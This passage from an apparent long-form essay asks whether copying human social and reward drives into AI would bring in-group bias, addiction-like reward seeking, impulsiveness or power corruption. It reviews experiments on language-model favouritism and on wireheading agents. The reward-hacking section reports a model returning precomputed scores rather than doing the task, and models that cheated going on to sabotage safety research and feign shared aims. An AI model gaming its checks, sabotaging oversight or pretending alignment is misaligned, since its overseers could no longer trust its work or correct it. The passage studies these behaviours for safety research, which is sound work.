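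The formula from the discussion of status, r = f × a × p, distinguishes indifference from spite. Suppose three people are in equal pain, so p is −0.5 for each. A teammate is a friend (f = 1) whose pain feels important (a = 0.8), so the reward is −0.4, a strong motive to help. A stranger might also count as a friend but feel much less important (a = 0.2), so the reward is only −0.1. A bitter rival feels as important as the teammate, but f is −1, so the reward is +0.4. The insiders and outsiders in an ordinary cooperation experiment may differ mainly in a, while the baseball fans had a negative f for their rivals. On this account, turning a stranger into a rival removes sympathy and also makes the person feel more important.

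The circuit responds to individuals, though, and it is less clear how it would respond to a group. Byrnes thinks people learn from everyday life to treat someone as a friend if that person wants to help them when they have a problem. A group label could come to mean the same thing if people with that label have usually been helpful. Byrnes's account would then be close to Yamagishi's, with learned expectations operating an innate switch. The Klee group is harder to explain, because the boys had no experience of it. They would have had to generalise from other groups, such as school teams, in which being on the same side had brought benefits.

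A reader's comment on *Social drives 1* raises harder cases. A soldier may feel real compassion for a wounded opponent and still want the other side to lose. People can admire a competitor's courage, and it can hurt more to be outdone by a close friend than by a stranger. A single switch could account for these cases if it moved from moment to moment, so that the wounded soldier briefly counted as a friend. But unless someone can predict when the switch will move, almost any reaction to anyone would fit the theory.

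### How sympathy can lead to indifference

Even without the two hostile rewards, Sympathy Reward can make people callous. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant, one way to feel better is to help the friend, but another is to stop noticing. Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to start:

- One may not think about the other person at all.
- One may look at the person without seeing a person, for instance by concentrating on a deformity or by thinking of them as an automaton.
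- One may see them as an enemy.
- One may feel that they don't matter much.
- One may believe that they are fine when they aren't.

All five spare a person distress, so reinforcement learning will tend to encourage them. This is the motivated reasoning of the previous section applied to other people. For example, a nurse on an overcrowded ward may come to think that the patients who complain most are exaggerating. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend at all. Approval Reward may be part of the explanation, since it is pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate. Anxiety also holds people's attention against their will, and people may have a separate drive to think about others and spend time with them.

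Sympathy can also harm people whom nobody dislikes. Someone desperate to help one sufferer may harm somebody else in the process, and Byrnes considers this the main truth in Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy* (2016). If sympathy is stronger for insiders, the harm will often fall on outsiders.

If an engineer gave a machine Sympathy Reward but neither of the hostile rewards, the machine would still have a reason to stop treating people in pain as people. That reason might be stronger in the machine than in a nurse if the engineer also left out anxiety and the wish for approval.

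### Whom would the machine care about?

None of these rewards can operate until something identifies a person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a later post, Byrnes suggests that the human brain has built-in detectors for cues such as faces, human speech, soft touch and the way people walk. Experience then extends these detectors. They reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between. Some care about flies, and someone who regards bees as little machines may change their mind after reading an essay or because their friends have started to care about bees.

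There is independent evidence for at least one such detector. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues showed newborn babies simple patterns on a moving paddle, and the babies followed a face-like pattern further than a scrambled one. Later research suggests that newborns may simply prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half. This would fit Byrnes's theory, which requires only a crude cue that usually picks out people. Such a cue would also make mistakes, as when people see a face in the front of a car.

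A machine with copied social drives could make two kinds of mistake. It might not recognise humans as something its sympathy applies to, and be as indifferent to them as people are to bacteria. Or it might care about the wrong things, as in Byrnes's example of a machine so concerned about teddy bears that it spends resources on them that could have gone to people. Byrnes cites a human case of the second mistake: Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he thought it was sentient. Whether that was a mistake depends on what one thinks about LaMDA, and Byrnes acknowledges a similar uncertainty about insects.

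Too much concern for teddy bears would be wasteful and odd, but a powerful machine indifferent to people could be lethal. However, if an engineer loosens the detector's criteria to avoid missing any humans, it will also accept more teddy bears.

Byrnes thinks ordinary machine learning could already supply detectors for human faces and speech. Engineers would also have more control than evolution did, and could tune the detectors to respond only to people. Byrnes would not include animals, because he thinks a machine that cares about people will treat animals as well as people want it to. The treatment of animals would then depend on human opinion, which has allowed factory farming.

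Detectors for faces and voices might also work badly for a machine. It would encounter many of the people affected by its decisions only as text or database rows, while other machines could have pleasant voices and animated faces. By these cues alone, a chatbot with an avatar would seem more like a person than a pensioner whose benefits the machine was calculating would. Humans have the same difficulty with distant strangers, but they have usually spent years around other people before they make decisions about people listed in a database. A machine that learned its social habits mainly among other machines might extend its concern to them first.

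The detector would not permanently fix whom the machine cares about, either. Whom people care about changes with what they learn, whom they admire and what is comfortable to believe. A machine that kept learning could change for the same reasons, including the wish to avoid an unpleasant feeling.

### Prejudice without a brain

In-group bias can also spread among agents that have no sympathy. Roger Whitaker, Gualtiero Colombo and David Rand (2018) simulated simple agents that could help one another at a loss to themselves. Each agent had a level of prejudice against outsiders and a rule for deciding whom to help based on reputation. Agents with the same level of prejudice formed a group. Occasionally, agents copied the settings of more successful ones. Prejudice spread, and the agents increasingly cooperated only within their groups.

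A simpler case shows why copying can have this effect. Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver, and that members of two groups help everyone. One agent stops helping outsiders. If its own group judges it only by how it treats insiders, it keeps 1 point each time and still receives as much help as before. It now has more points than its neighbours, so they copy it. Once everyone in both groups has stopped helping outsiders, each agent keeps the 1 point it used to give up to help an outsider but loses the 3 it used to receive from one, so everyone is worse off than before.

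In the simulations, prejudice was weaker when there were more distinct groups and when agents learned from outsiders as well as insiders. Copying a successful neighbour takes very little intelligence, so quite simple machines could develop prejudice. However, Whitaker and colleagues built in the ability to tell insiders from outsiders and a setting for prejudice. Their model therefore shows that prejudice can spread among agents capable of it, but not that it can arise among agents without such a setting. By contrast, the dominance hierarchies among Rachum and colleagues' reinforcement learners arose without being built in.

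### Language models in arbitrary groups

Language models learn from text that people have written about their own groups and others, and that text contains some of people's in-group bias. *Biases in cultural transmission of information* (2026) found that people were biased towards passing on positive information about their own group, and passed on information about it more accurately, even when the groups were minimal (based on trivial distinctions). Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text described "we" more positively and "they" more negatively, as did some of those with further training. Carefully selecting the training text greatly reduced the bias, which is good evidence that the text was a cause.

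Several researchers have also given language models Tajfel's task and found strong favouritism. For example, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* that agents favoured their own group when both groups were agents, but not when the researchers described the other group as human. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that such studies are flawed because the model divides points between two others and has nothing to lose.

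Chen ran about 4,400 small societies of language-model agents, using fifteen models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and received a log of what it and the agents it dealt with had done. Each agent then made separate decisions that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether it could see the group labels or the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus those it gave to the other.

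In the usual version of the task, the agent gets nothing whatever it decides, but Chen also tested a version in which it could keep points. Among the twelve models that had responded strongly to a bare label, this reduced the label's median effect from about 6 points to about 2. The wording of the usual version seems to have encouraged extreme choices. When Chen removed a sentence telling one small model that it would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. When the model could keep points, it never made such a choice.

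Choices in Tajfel's matrices also cost participants nothing, so the same criticism partly applies to the original experiments. Generosity was costly in the games that Balliet and colleagues reviewed, and favouritism was also small when nobody could return the favour.

When giving required a sacrifice, the agents' favouritism depended more on what they had seen in earlier rounds than on the group label. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, including the log of those rounds increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points. The effect generally grew with the number of rounds, and the agents also favoured strangers who shared their label but had never played. The log also made most models more generous overall. Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone divided the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other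 group.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving costs | Added by live history, giving costs | Invented log: groups favour themselves | Invented log: equal shares | Invented log: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
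| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

In every model, the bias nearly disappeared when the log showed equal shares and reversed when it showed generosity to outsiders. A fixed attachment to one's own group would not disappear so easily. Norms also shift bias in human groups, though less completely. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that reminding people of egalitarian values reduces their bias, while reminding them of loyalty increases it.

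The newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points evenly in the live games, but the invented logs suggest that Astra and Sonnet can still favour their own group. Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 live replies. Every agent in its society was another Astra, so each saw the others being fair and did the same. When Chen gave Astra a log in which groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by more than 5 points. It was responding to other agents' behaviour, since a log containing only its own supposed past favouritism had almost no effect. A society of Astras might therefore stay fair indefinitely, but a single Astra in an office with rival factions could take sides. Opus copied generosity towards the other group but largely did not copy favouritism towards its own, so a model can resist a bad example and still follow other examples.

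According to Chen, the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. But when each group favours itself, an agent's own side has also been generous to that agent, so the agent may be returning a favour. In another invented log, one member of the agent's group was stingy towards it and one outsider was generous, while the groups in general still favoured themselves. The 11 stronger OpenAI models preferred the generous outsider, and the four smallest still favoured their own group. The stronger models' choices therefore depended on who had treated them well. To separate conformity from reciprocity, one could show an agent a group whose members are generous to each other but have never given the agent anything.

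Chen also tested whether conformity could predict the agents' behaviour in other situations. When two members of an agent's own group robbed and blamed it while the rest went along, its stated attachment to the group turned negative on every OpenAI model. On 14 of the 15, nearly all the victims gave up three of their ten points to leave. A public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired the attachment better than an apology or the return of the points. Chen had expected this, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. Chen also predicted that agents would become more generous to the group as a whole after a member won a prize and shared it with the group. They did not, perhaps because one act is not enough to look like a norm.

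The size of these effects depends on the wording. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 points to about zero. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for nine of the more capable models. The tests on Claude were more limited and did not include the most capable Claude model.

Bias can affect what models believe as well as whom they reward. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented personalities and asked them questions. When an agent answered correctly by itself, the researchers had two other agents argue for different wrong answers. The first agent more often accepted the wrong answer from the one whose personality resembled its own. This preference nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the personalities, and telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits also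 reduced it. People tend to trust those who resemble them, so the models may have been playing their assigned characters well, but a wrong answer would still mislead a user who relied on it.

### What a copied drive might add

These results favour two of the four routes of inheritance. Language models pick up a tendency to speak well of "us" from human text, and whether they act on it depends largely on the behaviour around them. Whitaker and colleagues add that rewards from the situation can spread prejudice even among agents that have learned nothing from people. A company whose agents had split into factions could therefore begin by changing the records they see and the payoffs for helping outsiders.

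These experiments don't test a copied drive, because none of their agents had Sympathy Reward or a switch between friend and enemy. A copied drive might respond to the same events, but its effects might be much harder to undo. Suppose a machine with the full human set of social rewards sees rivals mistreat its group, and the switch changes from friend to enemy. The rivals' setbacks are now rewarding in themselves, so the machine learns to value whatever leads to them, just as the office assistant learned to value invitations. If the rivals later became friendly, a conforming agent would adjust as soon as most of the treatment recorded in its log was fair. The machine with the copied drive would first have to reclassify the rivals as friends, and it might have learned to avoid the evidence it would need to do so.

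An experimenter could look for this difference by building two kinds of reinforcement learner, identical except that one has the friend-or-enemy circuit. Both would go through a period of conflict, then a long period of even-handed treatment, and then get the chance to give up some of their own points to make a former rival lose points. A learner that only maximized points would have no reason to do this once it could gain nothing more from the rival's loss. If the learner with the circuit kept giving up points, it would have inherited something much closer to human spite than anything Chen found.

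## Addiction and impulsiveness

Unlike spite, addiction doesn't require a rival. A rat alone in a cage can become addicted to cocaine that it gets by pressing a lever. If addiction comes from the way the brain learns from reward, a machine that learned the same way might inherit it even if its designers left out every social drive. Addiction and impulsiveness are therefore a more direct test of the by-product route than status seeking or in-group bias, where a social drive could always be part of the cause.

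Addiction is hard to define. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist David Redish (2021) describes two common signs: people keep doing something they say they want to stop, and they keep doing it even when it requires great sacrifice. The second sign doesn't establish addiction by itself. People would give up almost anything for oxygen, and the gymnast Kerri Strug won praise for vaulting on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics.

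### Dopamine as an error signal

The usual explanation of addiction is that drugs interfere with prediction errors. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons signal these errors. The neurons fire in a burst when an animal unexpectedly gets food. If a tone regularly comes before the food, the burst gradually moves to the tone, and the food produces little response. If the food then doesn't arrive, firing drops below its normal level.

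An experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) showed that the signal also causes learning. A rat that already expects sugar after a tone learns very little about a visual cue that experimenters later add to the tone, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. When Steinberg and colleagues activated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the added cue. Activating the neurons at other times had no such effect.

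Cocaine raises dopamine chemically. Keiflin and Janak report that it still does so in rats that have learned exactly when to expect the drug, whereas the dopamine response to expected food fades.

### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that dopamine makes animals want things but has little effect on how much they like them, so enjoyment may not be why addicts take drugs. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, so researchers can judge from a rat's face whether it likes a taste. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum never chose to eat or drink, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no sign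 of liking it more.

There is similar evidence in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to anything associated with the drug. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or falls. The change can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) treats wanting as a combination of an animal's learning and its current brain state, so a familiar cue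 can suddenly become compelling without any new learning.

The distinction between wanting and liking makes an addicted machine easier to imagine. In the equations of reinforcement learning, a situation's value plays the role of wanting, and nothing corresponds to liking. A machine could therefore pursue something compulsively without enjoying it or anything else.

### A signal that learning cannot cancel

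The best-known mathematical model of addiction comes from Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. It adds a term, D, for the dopamine that a drug produces directly. Leaving out the discount for delay, the prediction error becomes:

δ = max(r + V(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The error is the larger of the two quantities, so it never falls below D, however well the animal has learned to expect the drug. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, food gives a reward of 1, and a drug gives the same reward plus a D of 1.

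| Times taken | Value of the food | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |

The food's value settles at 1, because the error disappears once the animal fully expects the food. The drug's value rises by at least 0.1 with every dose. It passes the food's maximum value after 7 doses and a natural reward of 10 after 97. Redish used a much smaller D of 0.025, so that the ordinary reward accounted for early use and compulsion developed slowly.

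The simulated user doesn't always choose the drug, because the choice also depends on what else is available. Redish suggests that this may be why giving people vouchers for staying off drugs works, though incompletely, and predicts that it will work best early on. Redish also thinks it very unlikely that values grow without limit in a real brain. In one version of the model, each dose reduces the effect of dopamine by 1 per cent. With the numbers above, the drug's value would level off at a little over 10.

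A programming mistake could do this to a computer program, though no molecule can. Suppose a bug stops the office assistant's prediction error from falling below 1 whenever it opens the staff newsletter. The assistant would eventually value the newsletter above praise, invitations and everything else. If the bug only added 1 to the reward or to the error, the newsletter's value would settle at 1, because the error could still fall to zero. To reproduce the addiction in Redish's model, a machine would therefore need both the brain's learning rule and something that kept the error above zero however much the machine had learned.

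### How the model did in animals

Tests of the model's predictions have had mixed results. One was that experienced users would have two bursts of dopamine, one for the cue and one for the drug. Brandon Aragona and colleagues (2009) found both bursts in rats, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens.

A drug that is always better than expected should also prevent blocking, because there is always an error to learn from. But Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) found normal blocking in rats that received cocaine. Every dose would also be expected to make the drug more valuable. Katherine Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should have become more attractive, but it did not.

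Redish suggests that the model may apply only to the minority of animals that become addicted. The best evidence for this comes from a 2014 experiment in which all the rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. People vary too, and Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted.

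This explanation reconciles the model with the evidence but weakens the case that addiction is simply a by-product of learning from reward. All the rats in these experiments presumably learned from prediction errors, so something else must make some of them vulnerable. The cause may also lie outside the learning system. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) argues that such models may be a poor match for addiction as people experience it.

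Because the error can't fall below D, the simulated animal learns nothing from a shock that arrives with the drug. If the shock is worth −5 and D is 1, the error is still 1. But real animals become insensitive to punishment only after prolonged drug use, as *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out.

*A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) revises Redish's model so that the brain compares every reward with a baseline, which drug use slowly raises. The drug's value then stays finite, blocking can occur, and ordinary rewards come to seem disappointing. Redish's original model predicts that drug users will go on learning normally about ordinary rewards. The revised version seems to fit people better, since a study described in Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward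 System* found weaker prediction-error signals in people with cocaine addiction.

How much a rat values cocaine also depends on the test. When each successive reward requires more lever presses, rats work harder for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin. When the same rats can choose between the two, they reliably take the saccharin. Redish thinks the tests engage different decision systems, one based on habit and one on planning. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation, that cocaine is a stimulant and makes rats press more. When rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward, so that this effect could wear off, they worked only about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water.

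Gambling addiction is harder to explain because it involves no drug. *Disordered gambling* notes that Redish's 2004 model implies that only drugs can cause addiction. In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a separate model in which a win raises the value a gambler assigns to a situation, while a loss leads the gambler to treat it as a different situation. Someone who loses at a slot machine might decide that it was the wrong machine or the wrong night, and so still value gambling. The simulated gamblers were especially susceptible to surprising wins and near misses.

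A machine could more plausibly inherit this failure, because it requires no outside interference with the error signal. Any agent that has to work out for itself which situations are alike could make the same mistake. For example, an assistant that was praised for one reckless shortcut might dismiss every later failure as a special case.

### Why people change their minds as a reward gets closer

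Drugs bring quick rewards and slow harm, so they appeal most to people who give little weight to the future. Everyone values a reward less if they have to wait for it, but the way its value falls affects whether they keep to their plans. With exponential discounting, a reward loses the same percentage of its value for each extra day of delay. With hyperbolic discounting, which describes people and animals better, a reward A after a delay of t days is worth:

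V = A / (1 + kt)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose someone can have $60 on a certain day or $100 five days later. The table shows what each option is worth to a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2, and to an exponential discounter for whom a reward loses 13 per cent of its value with each day of delay.

| | Value of $60 | Value of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 20 days before | 12.0 | 16.7 | $100 |
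| Hyperbolic, on the day | 60.0 | 50.0 | $60 |
| Exponential, 20 days before | 3.7 | 3.1 | $60 |
| Exponential, on the day | 60.0 | 49.8 | $60 |

An exponential discounter is impatient but sticks to their plans, whereas a hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for a larger reward and then takes a smaller one when it becomes available. A smoker does the same when they sincerely intend not to smoke tomorrow, but smoke when tomorrow comes.

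One of several explanations for the hyperbolic curve is uncertainty about risk. Some discounting is sensible, because something might prevent a person from collecting a later reward. A constant, known risk would produce an exponential curve, but Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a person who doesn't know how large the risk is should discount hyperbolically. This explains the shape of the curve better than it explains broken resolutions, because someone who reached the day safely would have learned that the risk was probably low, and so would still want to wait for the $100.

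The curve could also come from the structure of the brain. Redish's 2004 model combines many learners, each of which discounts exponentially at its own rate. Suppose one learner discounts a reward by 50 per cent for each day of delay and another by 1 per cent. The first day of delay reduces the average value by about 25 per cent, but the eleventh reduces what is left by only about 1 per cent, because by then the faster-discounting learner adds almost nothing to the average.

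A third possibility is that the future is hard to picture. Redish's later review reports that people discount future rewards less, and use less of a drug, after treatments that have them imagine specific future events in detail. Some researchers think this makes the later reward more concrete, while others think it shifts control from an impulsive system to a more deliberate one.

Most reinforcement learning programs discount future rewards exponentially, so they can be short-sighted without breaking their resolutions. An AI that copied the human mind by combining several learners with different degrees of patience would probably break its resolutions as people do. It would be hard to supervise, because even an honest statement of its plans for next month would be a poor guide to what it would do.

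### Rewards that satiate

Hunger differs from addiction in that eating reduces the desire to eat. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into a theory of reward. The body has a set point, or ideal level, for quantities such as blood sugar and temperature. An animal's drive is its distance from these set points:

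drive = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of each quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive increases. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = drive before − drive after

For a single quantity with a set point of 10, if n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal that adds 2 units takes a hungry animal from 4 to 6. The drive falls from 36 to 16, so the reward is 20. The same meal gives a reward of only 4 to an animal at 8, and −4 to one already at 10, because it overshoots the set point.

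In this theory, impatience is useful because it gives an animal a reason to eat sooner. Over any period, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. An animal that didn't discount future rewards would therefore value staying fed all day no more than starving until a large supper.

Rewards that shrink as a need is met might also make AI safer. *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) argues that an AI that maximises a fixed goal forever will magnify any small error in that goal, whereas human goals change with what people learn and the state of their bodies. A machine with such rewards would stop pursuing something once it had enough, before the error mattered much.

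The main objection is that an agent can always be more certain that it has reached its target. Suppose an agent wants exactly ten paperclips, and success is worth 1. If it is 99 per cent sure that it has ten, a recount that makes it 99.9 per cent sure is worth another 0.009, and the next might be worth 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes such an agent obsessively counting its paperclips, and Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it could keep acquiring resources to continue checking. If each recount used up 0.001 of value, the agent would stop after the first one. Other needs could have the same effect, as when a hungry person stops checking the locks. This is a reasonable remedy, but it gets weaker as checking uses up less value, and each added need is something else the agent might want to make certain of.

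The objection applies to agents that plan for the outside world to match their target, but hunger and thirst work more crudely. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will benefit the body, which would explain why animals seek out saccharin even though it has no calories. In an earlier experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in their mouths, but not for the same amount delivered directly to their stomachs. An agent that gets its reward from a sensor reading has no need to keep checking that the reading is accurate, and it has a reason to look for an easier way to produce that reading.

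*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested whether satiation prevents this by giving reinforcement learning agents a limited satisfaction signal. In more than one task, the agents wireheaded the signal, meaning that they obtained it without doing what it was supposed to reward. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed levers to stimulate their own brains through electrodes.

Limiting the total relief an agent can get doesn't prevent shortcuts, because the limit doesn't affect how the agent gets that relief. Suppose a shortcut brings 10 units of relief after one step, and the real task brings the same relief after 20. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent per step values the shortcut at 9 and the task at 1.2. The same discounting that keeps Keramati and Gutkin's animal near its set point would lead this agent to take the shortcut.

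Satiation could still limit the damage, since an agent that has had enough may stop. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could satisfy an AI's unintended wants when doing so takes few resources, so that the AI has less reason to evade their control. This should work for a want that stays the same size, but it would backfire with a want like the one in Redish's model, which grows every time the agent satisfies it.

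### Is reward hacking a kind of addiction?

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the developers did not intend. It resembles addiction because the agent pursues a signal and neglects what the signal was for. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce addiction in programs that played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave a larger immediate reward than ordinary food but made the snake grow much faster, which shortened the game. The agents scored lower than agents for which the drug was worthless.

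This is weak evidence of addiction. The agents ate only slightly more of the drug than of the food, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also derived a condition that would guarantee addiction. To meet it on their board, the drug had to be worth more than 55 times as much as the food, but it was worth at most 6 times as much. Above all, the drug gave an ordinary reward that, unlike D, the agents could learn to predict.

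Current language models provide clearer examples of reward hacking. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, had instead found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already calculated. METR asked the model ten times whether its cheating was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. Training had probably rewarded the model for passing tests, whatever it would have said about its methods. The mismatch between its answers and its behavior therefore doesn't require a struggle between wanting and judgment, although it resembles that of a smoker who admits that smoking is a mistake.

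A model that cheats to earn reward is more like a person eating saccharin than one taking cocaine. Saccharin tastes sweet without providing energy, but the error signal still works as it should. Similarly, the model learns correctly that cheating earns a reward. If developers fix the test and continue training, the reward disappears, and the resulting negative errors should weaken the habit. A finished model usually gets no more reward, so cheating a thousand times doesn't strengthen the habit.

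Reward hacking may be worse than addiction in another respect, because its effects can spread beyond the original behavior. Robinson and Berridge describe how wanting can become narrowly focused on a drug. In November 2025, however, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share its developers' aims. These effects largely disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, which suggests that they depended on how the model had learned to interpret cheating.

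Like any system that learns from a score, a brain-like AI would be at risk of reward hacking. Continuing to learn while in use could add to that risk. An AI office assistant that discovered it could set off its praise detector with a recording would learn to value the recording, then the speaker that played it, then whatever kept people away from the speaker. If its designers had also copied how the brain's current state affects wanting, the sight of a speaker might sometimes set off a craving. The designers could leave that feature out. They could also calculate the prediction error only from rewards and values and protect it from every other input. Evolution could not protect the brain's signal this way because it is carried by a chemical that drugs can raise.

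## Whether human drives stay safe in a far more powerful agent

Even a machine with healthy human drives and a well-protected error signal might behave worse than people do. Most people are fairly honest and considerate, but they live among others who are about as powerful and may catch them if they cheat. They also grow up slowly, in human bodies and among other people, and they can't copy themselves or rewrite their own minds. A very capable machine might share none of these conditions. If human decency depends on them, copying human drives might not be enough to make the machine behave decently.

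### What power does to people

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers on a simulated job. Half the students could raise pay, dock it or transfer workers, while the rest could only persuade. As MacLellan (2013) recounts in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, the students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence the workers. They also rated the workers lower, and only 35 per cent wanted to meet them for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 per cent of the other students.

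Part of this follows from the design, since the students without powers could only use persuasion. A manager who has just paid a worker to try harder also has reason to doubt that the worker is keen. MacLellan knew of no published replication and ran a small pilot. Students with institutional powers used them in only 1 of 16 attempts and did not clearly think less of their workers. The pilot is far too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but it fits MacLellan's suggestion that management norms have changed since 1972.

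In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), 162 students acted as leaders, and each made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, worth cash, with followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's total, or gain 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gained them 150 while their followers lost 180 in total. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly.

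| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, all participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option. Leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. A randomly chosen group got two extra followers in the second stage and the more lucrative option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. People who scored high on a test of honesty were less selfish at the start, but more power corrupted them as much as it did the others.

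However, these conditions differed in more than power. With three followers, the 60-point loss was split three ways, so each lost only 20, and a leader who hated to ruin anyone had less reason to hold back. The fourth option tripled the temptation. It also made two of the four choices selfish instead of one of three, so even leaders who chose at random would have looked more corrupt. In the second experiment, extra followers alone had a small effect that could have been chance (p = .06), and most of the change came with the more lucrative option. Some of the apparent corruption may therefore be an ordinary response to a larger payoff.

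Power also affects people differently. Its corrupting effect was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) suspected that power corrupts people with high testosterone by making them more narcissistic, and particularly more entitled. In a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, participants had the power to divide work between themselves and someone absent. Those who tended to think in terms of fair exchange gave the other person more of the work, while those who tended to care about others' needs took more themselves. *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm and Antonakis, cites this as evidence that power does not always have bad consequences.

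Other researchers dispute what power does to people. Live Science's *Power Doesn't Corrupt, Study Suggests* describes experiments in which students who had been thinking about power relied more on their own views and less on other people's. A machine with this tendency would be harder to flatter or bully, but also harder to correct. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes the antisocial effects to power over others, not to control over one's own life. If this is right, a designer could safely let a machine organise its own work but should be much more careful about putting it in charge of people.

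None of these experiments gave people nearly as much power over others as a far more capable machine would have. Experiments with three followers and a few dozen dollars can show the direction of an effect, but not whether it levels off as power grows. The fifth of powerful leaders who never broke their own rule might have kept it with a million followers, or might have broken it with ten. Political rulers provide evidence on a larger scale, but people who want power may be unusually corrupt to begin with. Even a dictator needs generals, has to sleep and eventually dies, so no human has ever been in the position of a machine that needed nobody.

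### When the chance of being caught disappears

Suppose that deceiving someone brings an agent a gain of g, that somebody detects the deception with probability p, and that the agent then suffers a penalty of c. If only the consequences hold the agent back, it will deceive when:

g > p·c

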